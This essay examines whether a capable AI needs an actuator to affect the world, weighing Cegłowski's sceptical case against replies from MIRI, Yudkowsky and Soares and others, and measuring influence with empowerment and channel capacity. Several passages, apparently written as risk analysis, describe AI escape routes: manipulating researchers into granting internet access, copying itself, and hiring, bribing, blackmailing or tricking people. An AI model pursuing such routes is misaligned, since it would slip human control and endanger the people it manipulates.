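# Whether a Powerful AI Needs an Actuator to Affect the World

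## What an actuator is and what the claim says

In engineering, an actuator is a part that turns a signal into movement. A common objection to the worry that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do great damage is that intelligence does nothing by itself, so gains in capability require an actuator before they matter. For example, a computer that has worked out how to empty a bank account has changed only its own memory. Before any money moves, something has to act on the computer's conclusion, such as a payment program that accepts its instructions or a clerk who follows its suggestions. The usual reply is that people, software, money and information can all serve as actuators.

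Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Actuator" has a narrow sense and a very broad one, and authors differ on whether a system's capability includes the things it can reach.

### Sensors, a decision process and actuators

In a machine, an actuator receives a control signal, which can be as weak as a small voltage, and uses energy from another source to produce force or motion. Computer scientists use the word more loosely. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A person's sensors are eyes and ears, and their actuators are hands, legs and the vocal tract. A decision process links the sensors to the actuators. Russell and Norvig describe it from the outside as a function that takes everything the agent has perceived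 so far and returns an action.

A thermostat has all of these parts. A thermometer reads the room's temperature, a rule compares the reading with the chosen setting, and a switch turns the heater on or off. If somebody cuts the wire between the switch and the heater, the rule still gives the same answer as before at every temperature, but the room stays cold.

In the *Agents and Environments* section of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth distinguish a controller, which issues commands, from a body, which contains the actuators that turn commands into actions. A command can fail to produce the intended action even when the hardware is intact. In their example, a program that buys household supplies might issue a command to buy 12 rolls of toilet paper at $2.10 and end up with none because the shop has sold out, the price has changed or the message was lost. Russell and Norvig remark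 that if a program is going to recommend walking, "the architecture had better have legs", where the architecture is the hardware that runs the program.

A language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, has no obvious actuator. Its sensor is the box where a user types, and its decision process is a long calculation that produces a string of characters, one fragment of a word at a time. Russell and Norvig would probably call the screen its actuator. In their list of example agents, a medical diagnosis system's actuator is its display of questions, tests, diagnoses, treatments and referrals, and they hold that software agents act by displaying things, writing files and sending packets over a network. By that usage nearly every program has an actuator, so the objection would apply to almost nothing. Even a pocket calculator has one, since, as they point out, one could view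 it as an agent that chooses to display "4".

### Channels, access and capability

A narrower definition keeps the question open. In the sense that matters for the objection, an *actuator* is a device or program that turns an output into a change in the world with no further decision by anyone. Examples are a motorised valve in a refinery and a trading program that places every order it receives. A screen is an actuator only for the light it gives off. Any further effect depends on a reader, who is an *intermediary*, meaning a person or organisation whose decision comes between an output and its effect. Poole and Mackworth's term "semi-autonomous agent" covers this case, since a human may supply the observations and carry out the task. An intermediary's *compliance* is the probability that it follows an output's recommendation or request.

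An *output channel* is any path by which a system's outputs can change something outside it, whether it runs through an actuator, an intermediary or several of each. The European Union's AI Act takes a similarly wide view. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the Act's definition into seven elements, the last of which is that a system's outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a program that only recommends can be an AI system under the Act, even though a person has to act on the recommendation.

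*Access* is the set of output channels a system has. Many authors call a single item of access an affordance. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. It lists monitors and the people looking at them, robotic actuators, programs that run code, and other language models that take the system's output as input. It also includes the number of people a system interacts with, so a model with a million users has wider access than an identical one with ten. A later report from the safety organisation, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), separates affordances from permissions, which are a system's authorisations to use them. For example, a system may have an email account, which is an affordance, but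 lack permission to send messages without a colleague's approval.

*Capability* is how well a system can work out what to say or do to reach a given result, whatever channels it has. The term is ambiguous because "can" is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish a generic ability from a specific one. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) gives a baseball example in which "Jian can hit a home run" describes a generic ability and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" describes a specific one. If Jian loses his bat, only the second statement becomes false.

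Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar line for AI systems, with one extra category. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any imaginable affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. A chatbot in cold storage, with no computer running it, has conversation among its absolute capabilities but not its contextual or reachable ones. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition among its reachable capabilities, because it could find an online calculator. Capability as defined above is close to their absolute kind. When somebody says that a model "can" send email, they may mean that it is able to write one, that it has a connected account, or both.

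### One sentence, three destinations

Suppose a language model receives readings from a chemical plant and writes "Close valve 4" in response. This changes some pixels on a screen in an unstaffed control room and adds a line to a log file. If no person or program ever reads the log, nothing further happens, and valve 4 stays open.

Suppose an operator is in front of the same screen. She reads the sentence, checks a gauge, judges the advice sound, and walks over and turns the wheel. The valve closes because she decided to close it, and on another day she might have refused. If operators at this plant follow nine in ten such messages, their compliance is 0.9, and the chance that the valve closes is slightly lower because valves sometimes stick.

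The sentence could instead go to a program that searches incoming text for the words "close valve" and powers the motor of whichever valve the text names. The valve closes within seconds. Nobody decides to close it, though somebody decided earlier to install the program. Commercial language models operate software in much this way. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

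Each time, the model received the same readings, performed the same arithmetic and produced the same characters. An engineer with a complete record of its internal workings could not tell from that record whether the valve had closed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that identical models can carry different risks, because one may sit in an isolated test environment while another talks to users, calls software tools or contributes to consequential decisions.

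However, the operator differs from the motor because she reads the whole message, while the program that drives the motor only checks for a fixed phrase. If the model had added, truly or falsely, that pressure in the line was 40% above the limit, she might have been more likely to turn the wheel. So compliance can depend on the content of the output, and therefore perhaps on how well the system chooses its words.

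### Three versions of the claim

The *strict version* is the claim that a system with no output channel has no effect. It concerns only effects that depend on what the system outputs. A sealed computer still draws current and warms the room, and a rival company may hurry its own work on hearing that the computer exists, but those effects don't depend on its outputs. Read that way, the strict version is close to true by definition, because if a system's outputs changed something outside it, the system must have had a channel, even if nobody had noticed it. People who take AI risk seriously have no reason to deny this. Sienicki and Sienicki, who write about human extinction, say for example that an AI system "needs some channel of influence to produce external effects."

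The dispute is about two stronger claims. The first, the *body version*, is that a system without a physical body cannot do serious physical harm. Refuting it would take only one well-documented case in which a bodiless system's outputs led, through people or machines, to a death or grave injury that would not have happened without them.

Critics and defenders of the claim would first have to agree on what a body is. Poole and Mackworth use the word for whatever holds the sensors and actuators, so a refinery controller has a body made of valves and pumps. On that definition, the body version of the claim nearly repeats the strict version. It is a more substantial claim if "body" has its ordinary meaning of limbs or wheels that belong to the system. Critics and defenders would also have to agree on attribution. If a person follows a system's output and does harm, a defender may answer that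 the person did it and the system only produced text. That may be right about responsibility, but it leaves open whether the harm would have occurred without the output, which is what matters for safety.

Defenders of the *limiting version* accept that AI systems have output channels and that people act on the outputs, but claim that narrow or supervised channels keep the effects small however capable the system is. A channel is narrow if it allows few distinct outputs or acts on few things, such as one that lets a system answer one yes-or-no question a day. It is supervised if somebody checks each output before it takes effect. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's example of a brilliant physicist who cannot get an unwilling cat into its carrier is an argument for something like this version.

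One could test the limiting version by raising the capability of the system while keeping its channel and supervision fixed. If the effects grew from small to large, the claim would be refuted. If they leveled off early, that would support it. The test requires a threshold for "small" and a measure of how wide a channel is. One candidate measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into later states of its surroundings. The words "however capable" make the claim very strong, since one exception at any level of capability would refute it, while tests can only cover systems that exist. A more cautious defender might claim only that effects stay small over the range of capability that anyone expects in the next few years.

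### Two meanings of "require"

"Capability gains require an actuator" is also ambiguous. It can mean that gains are worthless without a channel, or that gains don't change the channels, so a system that becomes far better at planning still has only the same screen and the same operator.

A little notation keeps these apart. Write *c* for capability, *a* for access and *E*(*c*, *a*) for the size of a system's effects on the world. Neither *c* nor *a* has an agreed scale, so this is a sketch and not a model one could put numbers into. That gains are worthless without a channel amounts to

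*E*(*c*, 0) = 0 for every *c*.

That gains leave the channels alone is a statement about access: *a* does not change when *c* does. If access does respond to capability, a small gain in capability changes the effects by

d*E*/d*c* = ∂*E*/∂*c* + (∂*E*/∂*a*) × (d*a*/d*c*).

The term ∂*E*/∂*c* is the system's gain from making better use of the channels it already has. The product after it is the gain from wider channels, which is zero if the channels stay fixed. As a simple example, suppose *E* is *c* times *a*. Doubling capability doubles the effects if access stays fixed, and quadruples them if access doubles as a result.

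The limiting version is the claim that for small *a*, *E* stays under some modest bound however large *c* becomes. Together with the premise that *a* stays small as *c* grows, it forms a complete argument that greater capability is not dangerous. The claim that *E*(*c*, 0) = 0, on its own, covers only systems with no channel at all.

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can increase without the other. For instance, training a model on a fixed collection of text raises its capability even though its outputs reach almost nothing outside training. They also write that the two may become positively correlated once capability is high. This is consistent with orthogonality, because two things that can change independently may still tend to increase together. A person's skill can grow without their savings, for example, even if the two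 usually grow together.

Several mechanisms could produce such a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a very capable system is a more attractive target for thieves, who could spread copies of it beyond its developer's control. They also describe a hypothetical system whose only link to the outside is a single terminal used by researchers, and which manipulates those researchers into granting it internet access. Stix and colleagues share that concern about future systems and add that as AI systems improve, the economic and strategic incentives to give them broader affordances and permissions grow stronger. Greater capability could also reduce access, since a company alarmed by its newest model may connect it to less than it allowed the model before.

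## The case that intelligence alone does nothing, and the direct replies

Maciej Cegłowski's example of the physicist and the cat comes from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk whose text is on his website, Idle Words. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same title describes how a machine that redesigned itself could quickly pass human intelligence and become very dangerous. In Cegłowski's paraphrase, the machine would become capable enough to persuade people to give it access to factories, synthesise DNA for it or connect it to the internet.

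Cegłowski doubts that persuasion would get the machine very far. He did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI starts out without a body, so it can affect the world only by talking to people.
2. Even a very large advantage in intelligence does not let one creature make another do what it is unwilling to do.
3. So an AI can bring about only what people are already willing to do.

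A few months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski imagines that Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking is far more intelligent than the cat and knows a lot about how cats behave, but he is paralysed, so he can do nothing if the cat is unwilling. Cegłowski says that even a whole career spent studying feline motivation would not have let Hawking talk the cat into it. He expects the objection that choosing a disabled man is cheating, and replies that an AI would at first be in the same position, because it would be sitting on a server and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants."

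Cegłowski concedes quite a lot here, because people are an output channel. He is claiming that this channel is weak, not that an AI would have no effect or would need a body to have one.

MIRI replies that in a modern economy "an internet connection is enough". Programs already place stock trades. A program with a connection could also open an email account, hire freelancers, phone people in a synthetic voice, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could hire somebody through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. This reply assumes that somebody has already connected the program to the internet, whereas Cegłowski has in mind an earlier stage, when it can only converse. That assumption is harder to dispute now than it was in 2017, because companies now sell language models with software tools attached.

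A more basic problem with the analogy is that Hawking could have asked a nurse to help. He spoke through a computer, and the people around him acted on what he said. The example shows that he could not persuade a cat, but it is not evidence about his influence over people. MIRI argues that people are more social and collaborative than cats and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so they are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail through text alone. A cat cannot understand an offer of £50, a warning that the house is on fire or an explanation that the vet will make it feel better.

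However, some of the differences between people and cats favour Cegłowski. A person can suspect a trick, check a claim, ask a colleague or unplug the machine, and Hawking's cat could do none of these things. So people may not be the easier audience for every request, since that depends on how readily they comply and what they do when they refuse.

It also depends on how many people there are to ask. Hawking has one cat, while an AI with many users can put the same request to all of them. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is then

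1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 95% when *n* is 300. But if each person who refuses has a 1% chance of reporting the request, the chance of at least one report is also about 95%. I.e. low compliance does not by itself keep effects small, and neither does a large audience by itself make them large.

The argument's conclusion also leaves room for an AI to have very large effects, even if it can bring about only what people are willing to do. A courier may willingly deliver a parcel without knowing what is inside or who is paying, and many such errands, each acceptable on its own, might add up to something that nobody would have accepted as a whole. To rule this out, Cegłowski would need the further premise that people understand what they are contributing to.

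Another reason he gives for doubt is that an AI far more intelligent than people might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. This seems possible for an arbitrary mind, but it fits language models poorly because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while people have no comparable record of how cats think. If he is right, persuasive skill would peak at some intermediate level of intelligence, and a system at that level would still be a concern.

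### Einstein's cat and the emus

Cegłowski strengthens the argument with the example of a physicist who has a working body. Albert Einstein, who was apparently burly, would still have to use force on an unwilling cat. Force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might fight back effectively. Cegłowski's next example is an army. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers in trucks with mounted machine guns set out to massacre emus that were troubling farmers. As Cegłowski tells it, the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

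Einstein has arms and the soldiers have guns, so neither lacks an actuator. These examples support the claim that intelligence and actuators together can still fail to achieve a particular goal. That would help Cegłowski's wider case, since it would make even a well-connected AI less alarming, but it doesn't support the idea that actuators are what an AI is missing.

MIRI thinks Einstein could manage without force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. It replies to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. For example, people used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes are fast and lay thousands of eggs, but researchers can give males a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until too few females remain to sustain the population.

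The reply is that one failed campaign, such as the Australian army's against emus, is weak evidence about what the cleverer side will eventually manage. But cities still have rats, and MIRI accepts that human dominance over other species is imperfect. The reply also assumes that there will be further encounters. The army could have come back with a better plan, but people might disconnect an AI after its first failed attempt.

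### Permission to act

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, thinks that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends "in large part" on humans deciding to give it "executive control", the power to take decisions and carry them out. In *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, published by The Conversation in July 2023, he writes that he was relaxed about AI for years because he thought of it as an adviser, but that executive control worries him. For example, AI can already guide somebody through each step of building a conservatory. A future system might manage the project, choosing the contractors and paying them out of the owner's budget. A system that reads X-rays might similarly go from suggesting a diagnosis to prescribing the drugs.

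Thierry distinguishes an AI adviser, which works through an intermediary, from an AI executive, which works through an actuator. If mass harm requires an actuator, and people decide which actuators an AI gets, people can prevent mass harm by withholding them. Thierry means this more as a warning than as reassurance, since he points out that AIs already drive cars and fly military aircraft.

One of his own examples doesn't fit the argument. Most of his scenarios involve direct control, such as an AI that crashes all of the roughly 22,000 planes in the air at one time. But he adds that a sufficiently intelligent system might fake an attack on a country with nuclear weapons and so provoke humans to retaliate. The AI could do this without being given control of a missile, but it would still need some way to influence the information officials see, which is the kind of access an adviser has.

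An adviser has nearly the same effects as one that can act directly if people nearly always follow its advice. If doctors accept 99% of the treatments a system recommends, removing the doctors changes one case in a hundred, though that case could be the important one if a doctor would have noticed a lethal dose. So withholding direct control helps most where the person reviewing the output can recognise a bad one, and probably helps much less where the output is a plausible forgery.

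### Capability and power

Cegłowski also makes an argument about resources. In the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, a professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but the castaways never manage to build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip. He concludes that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation more than to individual minds. MIRI replies that a server farm could hold a great many Einsteins, who would share each new insight immediately. That answers the point about individual minds but not the one about equipment, because a thousand more chip designers on the island would still have no factory. The better reply is that, unlike the stranded designers, an AI with an internet connection and some money can order chips from manufacturers.

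In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, the ability to modify one's environment. The stranded chip designers still have their capability but have lost most of their power. In the notation used earlier, power is close to *E*(*c*, *a*), which depends on access as well as capability. Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to argue that human labour will not become superfluous. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their view, people and organisations keep control, and controlling AI becomes a growing share of people's work.

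Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, sets out the causal steps. Developers turn models into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limits. For example, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after their first release, and air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. They infer that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with Kapoor, he also holds that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

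The distinction seems right, and it exposes the common mistake of treating "more intelligent" as if it meant "more powerful". But it does not show that an AI's power stays the same as its capability grows. Human choices are external to an AI in that it cannot rewrite them as it might rewrite its own code. Its outputs can still influence those choices, and so can the money a company expects to make by connecting it to more things. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits are "(and should be)" external, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, so some of the limits will disappear if people don't follow the prescription.

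Another of their predictions would fill part of this gap. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right about persuasion, a more capable AI would be little better at getting people to comply in this way.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can adequately control AI without first giving it the right goals (alignment). On forecasting, Alexander argues that evolution on the African savanna never selected for the best possible forecasting score, so there is no particular reason to think humans achieved it. Narayanan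 and Kapoor answer that he has misunderstood the comparison, because they define human ability as what people can do with their tools, which increasingly include AI.

Even if the persuasion forecast is correct, I don't think it helps the objection much. Trained human persuaders already get people to act against their own interests, so an AI that only matched them but held a million conversations at once could act through many people. Its targets would often be ordinary employees without special tools. The forecast also doesn't cover people who help an AI because it pays them, since taking paid work is usually in their interest.

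### Software and what interprets it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett gives a more technical reason for doubting claims about disembodied intelligence. Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett sees the same division in AI research, with software as the mind and hardware as the body, and calls it computational dualism. He thinks this view is mistaken because software is only a configuration of hardware, and what a program does depends on whatever interprets it.

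Write *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the interpreter and *f*₃ for the surroundings in which the system pursues its goals. What matters for success is then

*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)),

and nobody can work that out from *f*₁ alone. As a toy example, take a program that steers a cart through a maze by printing 0s and 1s. One cart turns left on a 0 and another turns right. The same program takes the first cart to the exit and drives the second into a wall.

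Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours simple explanations of what it has observed and chooses actions accordingly. Researchers initially thought that it represented an upper bound on intelligence. But how simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, as it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. It matters more for an agent that acts, because its actions affect what it observes. If the agent starts out convinced that opening a certain door is fatal, it may never open the door and never find out that it was wrong. So the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent holds only relative to a particular machine.

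Bennett replaces dualism with a view of the mind as part of its environment. Each system works within an "abstraction layer", roughly the finite set of statements its hardware can express, and this layer limits its intelligence. Within a fixed layer, a system generalises best by adopting the least specific policy consistent with the correct outputs it has seen. How much this helps depends on the layer and the task. For example, he remarks that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving. He thinks the analysis suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can adapt to a very wide range of tasks, will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

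This is a good argument against ranking programs in the abstract, but it is less effective against worries about actual systems, which run on particular computers with particular connections. Once *f*₂ and *f*₃ are fixed, one program can still be far better than another. The upper bound depends on the layer, and the argument gives no reason to think it is near human level.

Bennett's view also raises a problem for the objection it seems to support. He agrees that when someone solves a maths problem with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. By that standard, giving an AI a search engine and a bank account might make it more intelligent as well as better connected. The objection assumes a highly intelligent system connected to nothing, but on this view it is doubtful whether "highly intelligent" means anything for such a system.

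### Lists of possible channels

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They attribute the belief that AIs are stuck in a box to "a failure of imagination", and argue that running on a company's servers does little to confine an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet. It could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking, as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They mention the users who demanded the return of the chatbot model GPT-4o and the crowd that a language model drew to a non-existent Halloween parade. With direct use of the internet, an AI could also do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do. They add that companies might put AIs in charge of fleets of robots without any prompting, and that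 a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

*Memetic Judo #2*, an online compendium of "incorporal switches and levers", gives a more detailed reply to people who aren't afraid of AI as long as it has no body and depends on humans for its servers and power. It covers hacking, renting or stealing computing power, trading, remote work, impersonation, bribery, blackmail and setting up companies. The AI it describes has expert human skill in most fields that don't require physical manipulation, including programming, psychology and law. This AI can also work very fast and copy itself, but the argument doesn't assume superintelligence. The compendium also gives a shorter answer, credited to Karl von Wendt: if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own.

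These replies seriously weaken the body version. A crime boss in a cell can have somebody killed by passing on a message, and an AI can also write a message. This is an analogy, not a documented case of an AI doing it, but a defender of the body version would have to explain what the crime boss's body contributed to the killing.

The comparisons are less effective against the limiting version. A crime boss usually built his organisation before he went to prison, and the people outside already feared him or depended on him for money. Most prisoners have much the same telephones and visiting hours and run nothing. A dictator likewise has soldiers who already obey. The comparisons show that very large effects can pass through a narrow channel when the people at the other end readily comply, but not how a newcomer with no organisation would get people to comply, or that being cleverer is the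 main thing that would help.

A long list of routes can also mislead. Suppose an AI has ten possible routes to some harmful result, each with a 20% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but if a single obstacle determines whether all ten work, the chance is still 20%. Most of the routes in *Memetic Judo #2* run through an internet connection, so cutting it would close them together. Overseers who noticed the first attempt might also prevent the other nine. Showing that the channels suffice would require knowing how much each carries, how often people comply and who is watching, which a list of examples doesn't supply.

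Both replies also appeal to channels that nobody has thought of. The compendium reasonably admits that it is incomplete, since a much more capable system probably would find options that its opponents had missed. But one can make this argument against any safeguard, and it is most convincing where there is a track record. People find many previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular hardware and software every year, as the compendium points out, so it is reasonable to assume that many remain, but there is no comparable record of how often laboratory assistants can be persuaded to work for an AI.

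### Capability, autonomy and access

In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki put the relationship in a form that both sides could mostly accept:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action.

Autonomy here means how far a system can choose and carry out actions with limited human intervention. A system that writes "Close valve 4" and stops has little autonomy. It would have more if it then checked whether the flow had stopped and, if not, messaged a second operator, even though it would still be using the same kind of channel.

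The plus signs mean that the properties are combined, not added, and the arrow does not mean that harm will follow. The expression covers only systems that act with some independence. Someone who misuses a system can supply the autonomy and much of the access, and a narrow capability can have serious consequences if it operates through a powerful interface. A fuller version adds persistence (how long the activity continues) and strategic competence (skill at dealing with others who respond). This version has no formula for combining the five factors and no scale for measuring the result.

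Sienicki and Sienicki agree with Cegłowski and with Narayanan and Kapoor that intelligence alone is not enough. They also agree with those writers' critics that a conversation counts as access, because even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. They leave open whether access stays fixed as capability grows, and they do not assume that the factors are independent. They think that restricting access can reduce the consequences of a failure without changing the model, provided that the restriction is enforceable and that people or connected systems do not offer a way around it.

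## Measuring how much a system can change through a channel

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures any channel in bits, whether the channel is a cable, a robot arm or a screen that somebody is reading. This provides part of the information missing from a list of possible channels. Some parts of the objection can then be proved, while others need further assumptions, although bits do not measure how much an outcome matters.

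### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty. Suppose somebody at a chemical plant is about to close one of eight valves, and each is equally likely. An observer could identify the valve with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of candidates, so the entropy is 3 bits. If everybody already knows that it will be valve 4, the entropy is 0 bits. Uneven chances give values in between. For instance, a single valve that is open 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a valve that is open half the time. For possibilities with probabilities *p*(*x*), the general formula is

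*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains after somebody learns *Y*. A logbook with the number of the closed valve removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. A logbook that only has "odd" or "even" removes 1 bit, and a logbook from an unrelated plant removes none.

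Mutual information can be applied to influence by taking the system's action as one quantity and the later state of its surroundings as the other. If an inspector who sees only the plant can work out afterwards which message the system sent, the choice of message made a difference. However, mutual information depends on how the system happens to behave. If the system sends "Close valve 4" every time, the inspector learns nothing from finding valve 4 closed, and the mutual information is zero even though the message caused the valve to close.

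### Empowerment

*Empowerment* avoids this problem by taking the maximum over all the ways the system could mix its actions:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and the maximum is over the probabilities of the different actions. Engineers call the same quantity the capacity of a channel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, credit Klyubin and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for robots and a possible description of what drives organisms. They begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because owning one leaves them with more options.

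In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in a maze that can step in four directions or stand still has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all the neighbouring squares are free. If walls surround it, all five actions leave it in the same square, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The thermostat with a cut wire also has 0 bits of influence over the heater, because neither of its commands changes the heater.

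Salge and colleagues count only states that the agent's own sensors can later distinguish, so a system that could launch a missile but never find out whether it had done so would score zero. For questions about safety, counting distinct states of the surroundings makes more sense, whether or not the system can perceive them.

Now suppose that a system advises an operator by sending one of eight messages, each naming a valve to close. The operator carries out a message with probability 0.5 and otherwise visibly ignores it, leaving every valve open. If the system uses all the messages equally often, the inspector starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about which one it sent. Half the time the inspector finds a closed valve and the uncertainty falls to zero. The other half of the time all the valves are open and it stays at 3 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits on average, so the mutual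 information is

3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 bits.

No other mix of messages does better, so this is the system's empowerment. With *n* messages and compliance *q*, empowerment is *q* log₂ *n* bits. Doubling the compliance to 1 would double empowerment to 3 bits, while doubling the number of messages to 16 would add only half a bit.

The capacity depends partly on the inspector being able to see when the operator ignores a message. If the operator closed a valve at random whenever she ignored the advice, the inspector could not tell whether she had followed it or chosen the valve by chance, and the capacity would fall to about 0.78 bits.

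Empowerment does not depend on how clever the system is, because it is a maximum over everything the system could send. An eight-sided die would have the same 1.5 bits if its rolls appeared on the operator's screen. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. So empowerment is a candidate measure of access, the *a* in *E*(*c*, *a*), not of capability.

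Whether a channel stays fixed while capability grows depends on how finely one describes the actions. If an action is "recommend valve 4", the operator complies with probability 0.5. If an action is a particular string of 500 words, the possible actions include every argument, plea and lie of that length, and she might follow some of them nine times in ten. If equally effective wording existed for each valve, the capacity would be 2.7 bits, even if no existing system could find that wording. A more persuasive system therefore has a wider channel under the coarse description, while under the fine description it has learned to use more of a channel that was always that wide. The choice of description doesn't change the system's effects on the plant.

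A system could also be wrong about its own channels. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The two converge as the agent's beliefs become more accurate. For example, a model whose log files feed into a maintenance program has a channel to the machinery even if neither it nor its developers have noticed the connection. A more capable model may be more likely to notice it.

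### The narrowest link

An adviser's effects pass along a chain. The system produces an output *A*, a person responds with some behaviour *B*, and the world ends up in a state *C*. If the output affects the world only by way of the person, then

*I*(*A*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *B*) and *I*(*A*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *C*).

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It holds because two messages that lead the person to behave in exactly the same way also lead to the same world. Nothing later in the chain can restore a distinction that the person's behaviour has lost. So a chain can carry no more information than the link with the lowest capacity.

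For example, a system that can write any of a million different reports can send about 20 bits, but if the reader can only open or close one valve, at most 1 bit gets through to the plant. The limit is also 1 bit if the system can only switch a lamp on or off, even if the person watching the lamp controls a thousand such valves and so has 1,000 bits of influence over the plant.

The chain can have a lower capacity than any of its links. Suppose an adviser sends messages, each chosen from eight possibilities and so carrying up to 3 bits. A secretary passes on half of them, and the operator carries out half of those that reach her. Each link has a capacity of 1.5 bits per message, but only a quarter of the messages have any effect, so the chain's capacity is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 bits per message.

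This is good formal support for the limiting version of the claim, at least where a link is narrow. Supervision does not necessarily make a link narrow. A supervisor who approves or rejects each report makes a one-bit decision, but an approved report still reaches its reader with all its content. If she approves 90% of them, the 20 bits shrink only to about 18. She can still help by rejecting the dangerous reports, if she can recognise them.

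The bound also assumes that the system has no way around the link. The capacities of separate channels add up, so a system that advises ten independent operators through channels of 1.5 bits each has a total capacity of 15 bits. In a conversation, the system's later messages also depend on how people reacted to earlier ones. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out that the plain inequality then doesn't apply, because the actions reflect past states as well as the agent's goal. They instead use directed information, which at each step counts only what the actions so far add to an observer's knowledge of the next state, given the earlier states.

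### Knowledge without an actuator

So far the system has acted without observing anything. A capable system would also know things about the world, but a theorem in control theory limits how much that knowledge can help. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without observing, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop, or feedback, controller observes first and chooses its action based on what it observes, like a thermostat.

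They measure success by how far the controller reduces the entropy of the thing it controls. A thermostat does well by this standard if the room ends up near 20°C whatever its temperature was at the start. Lower entropy isn't all there is to control, because a room that is reliably at 45°C has low entropy too, but a controller that cannot reduce uncertainty cannot reliably bring about any particular result. Their theorem is

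Δ*H*(feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(open loop) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

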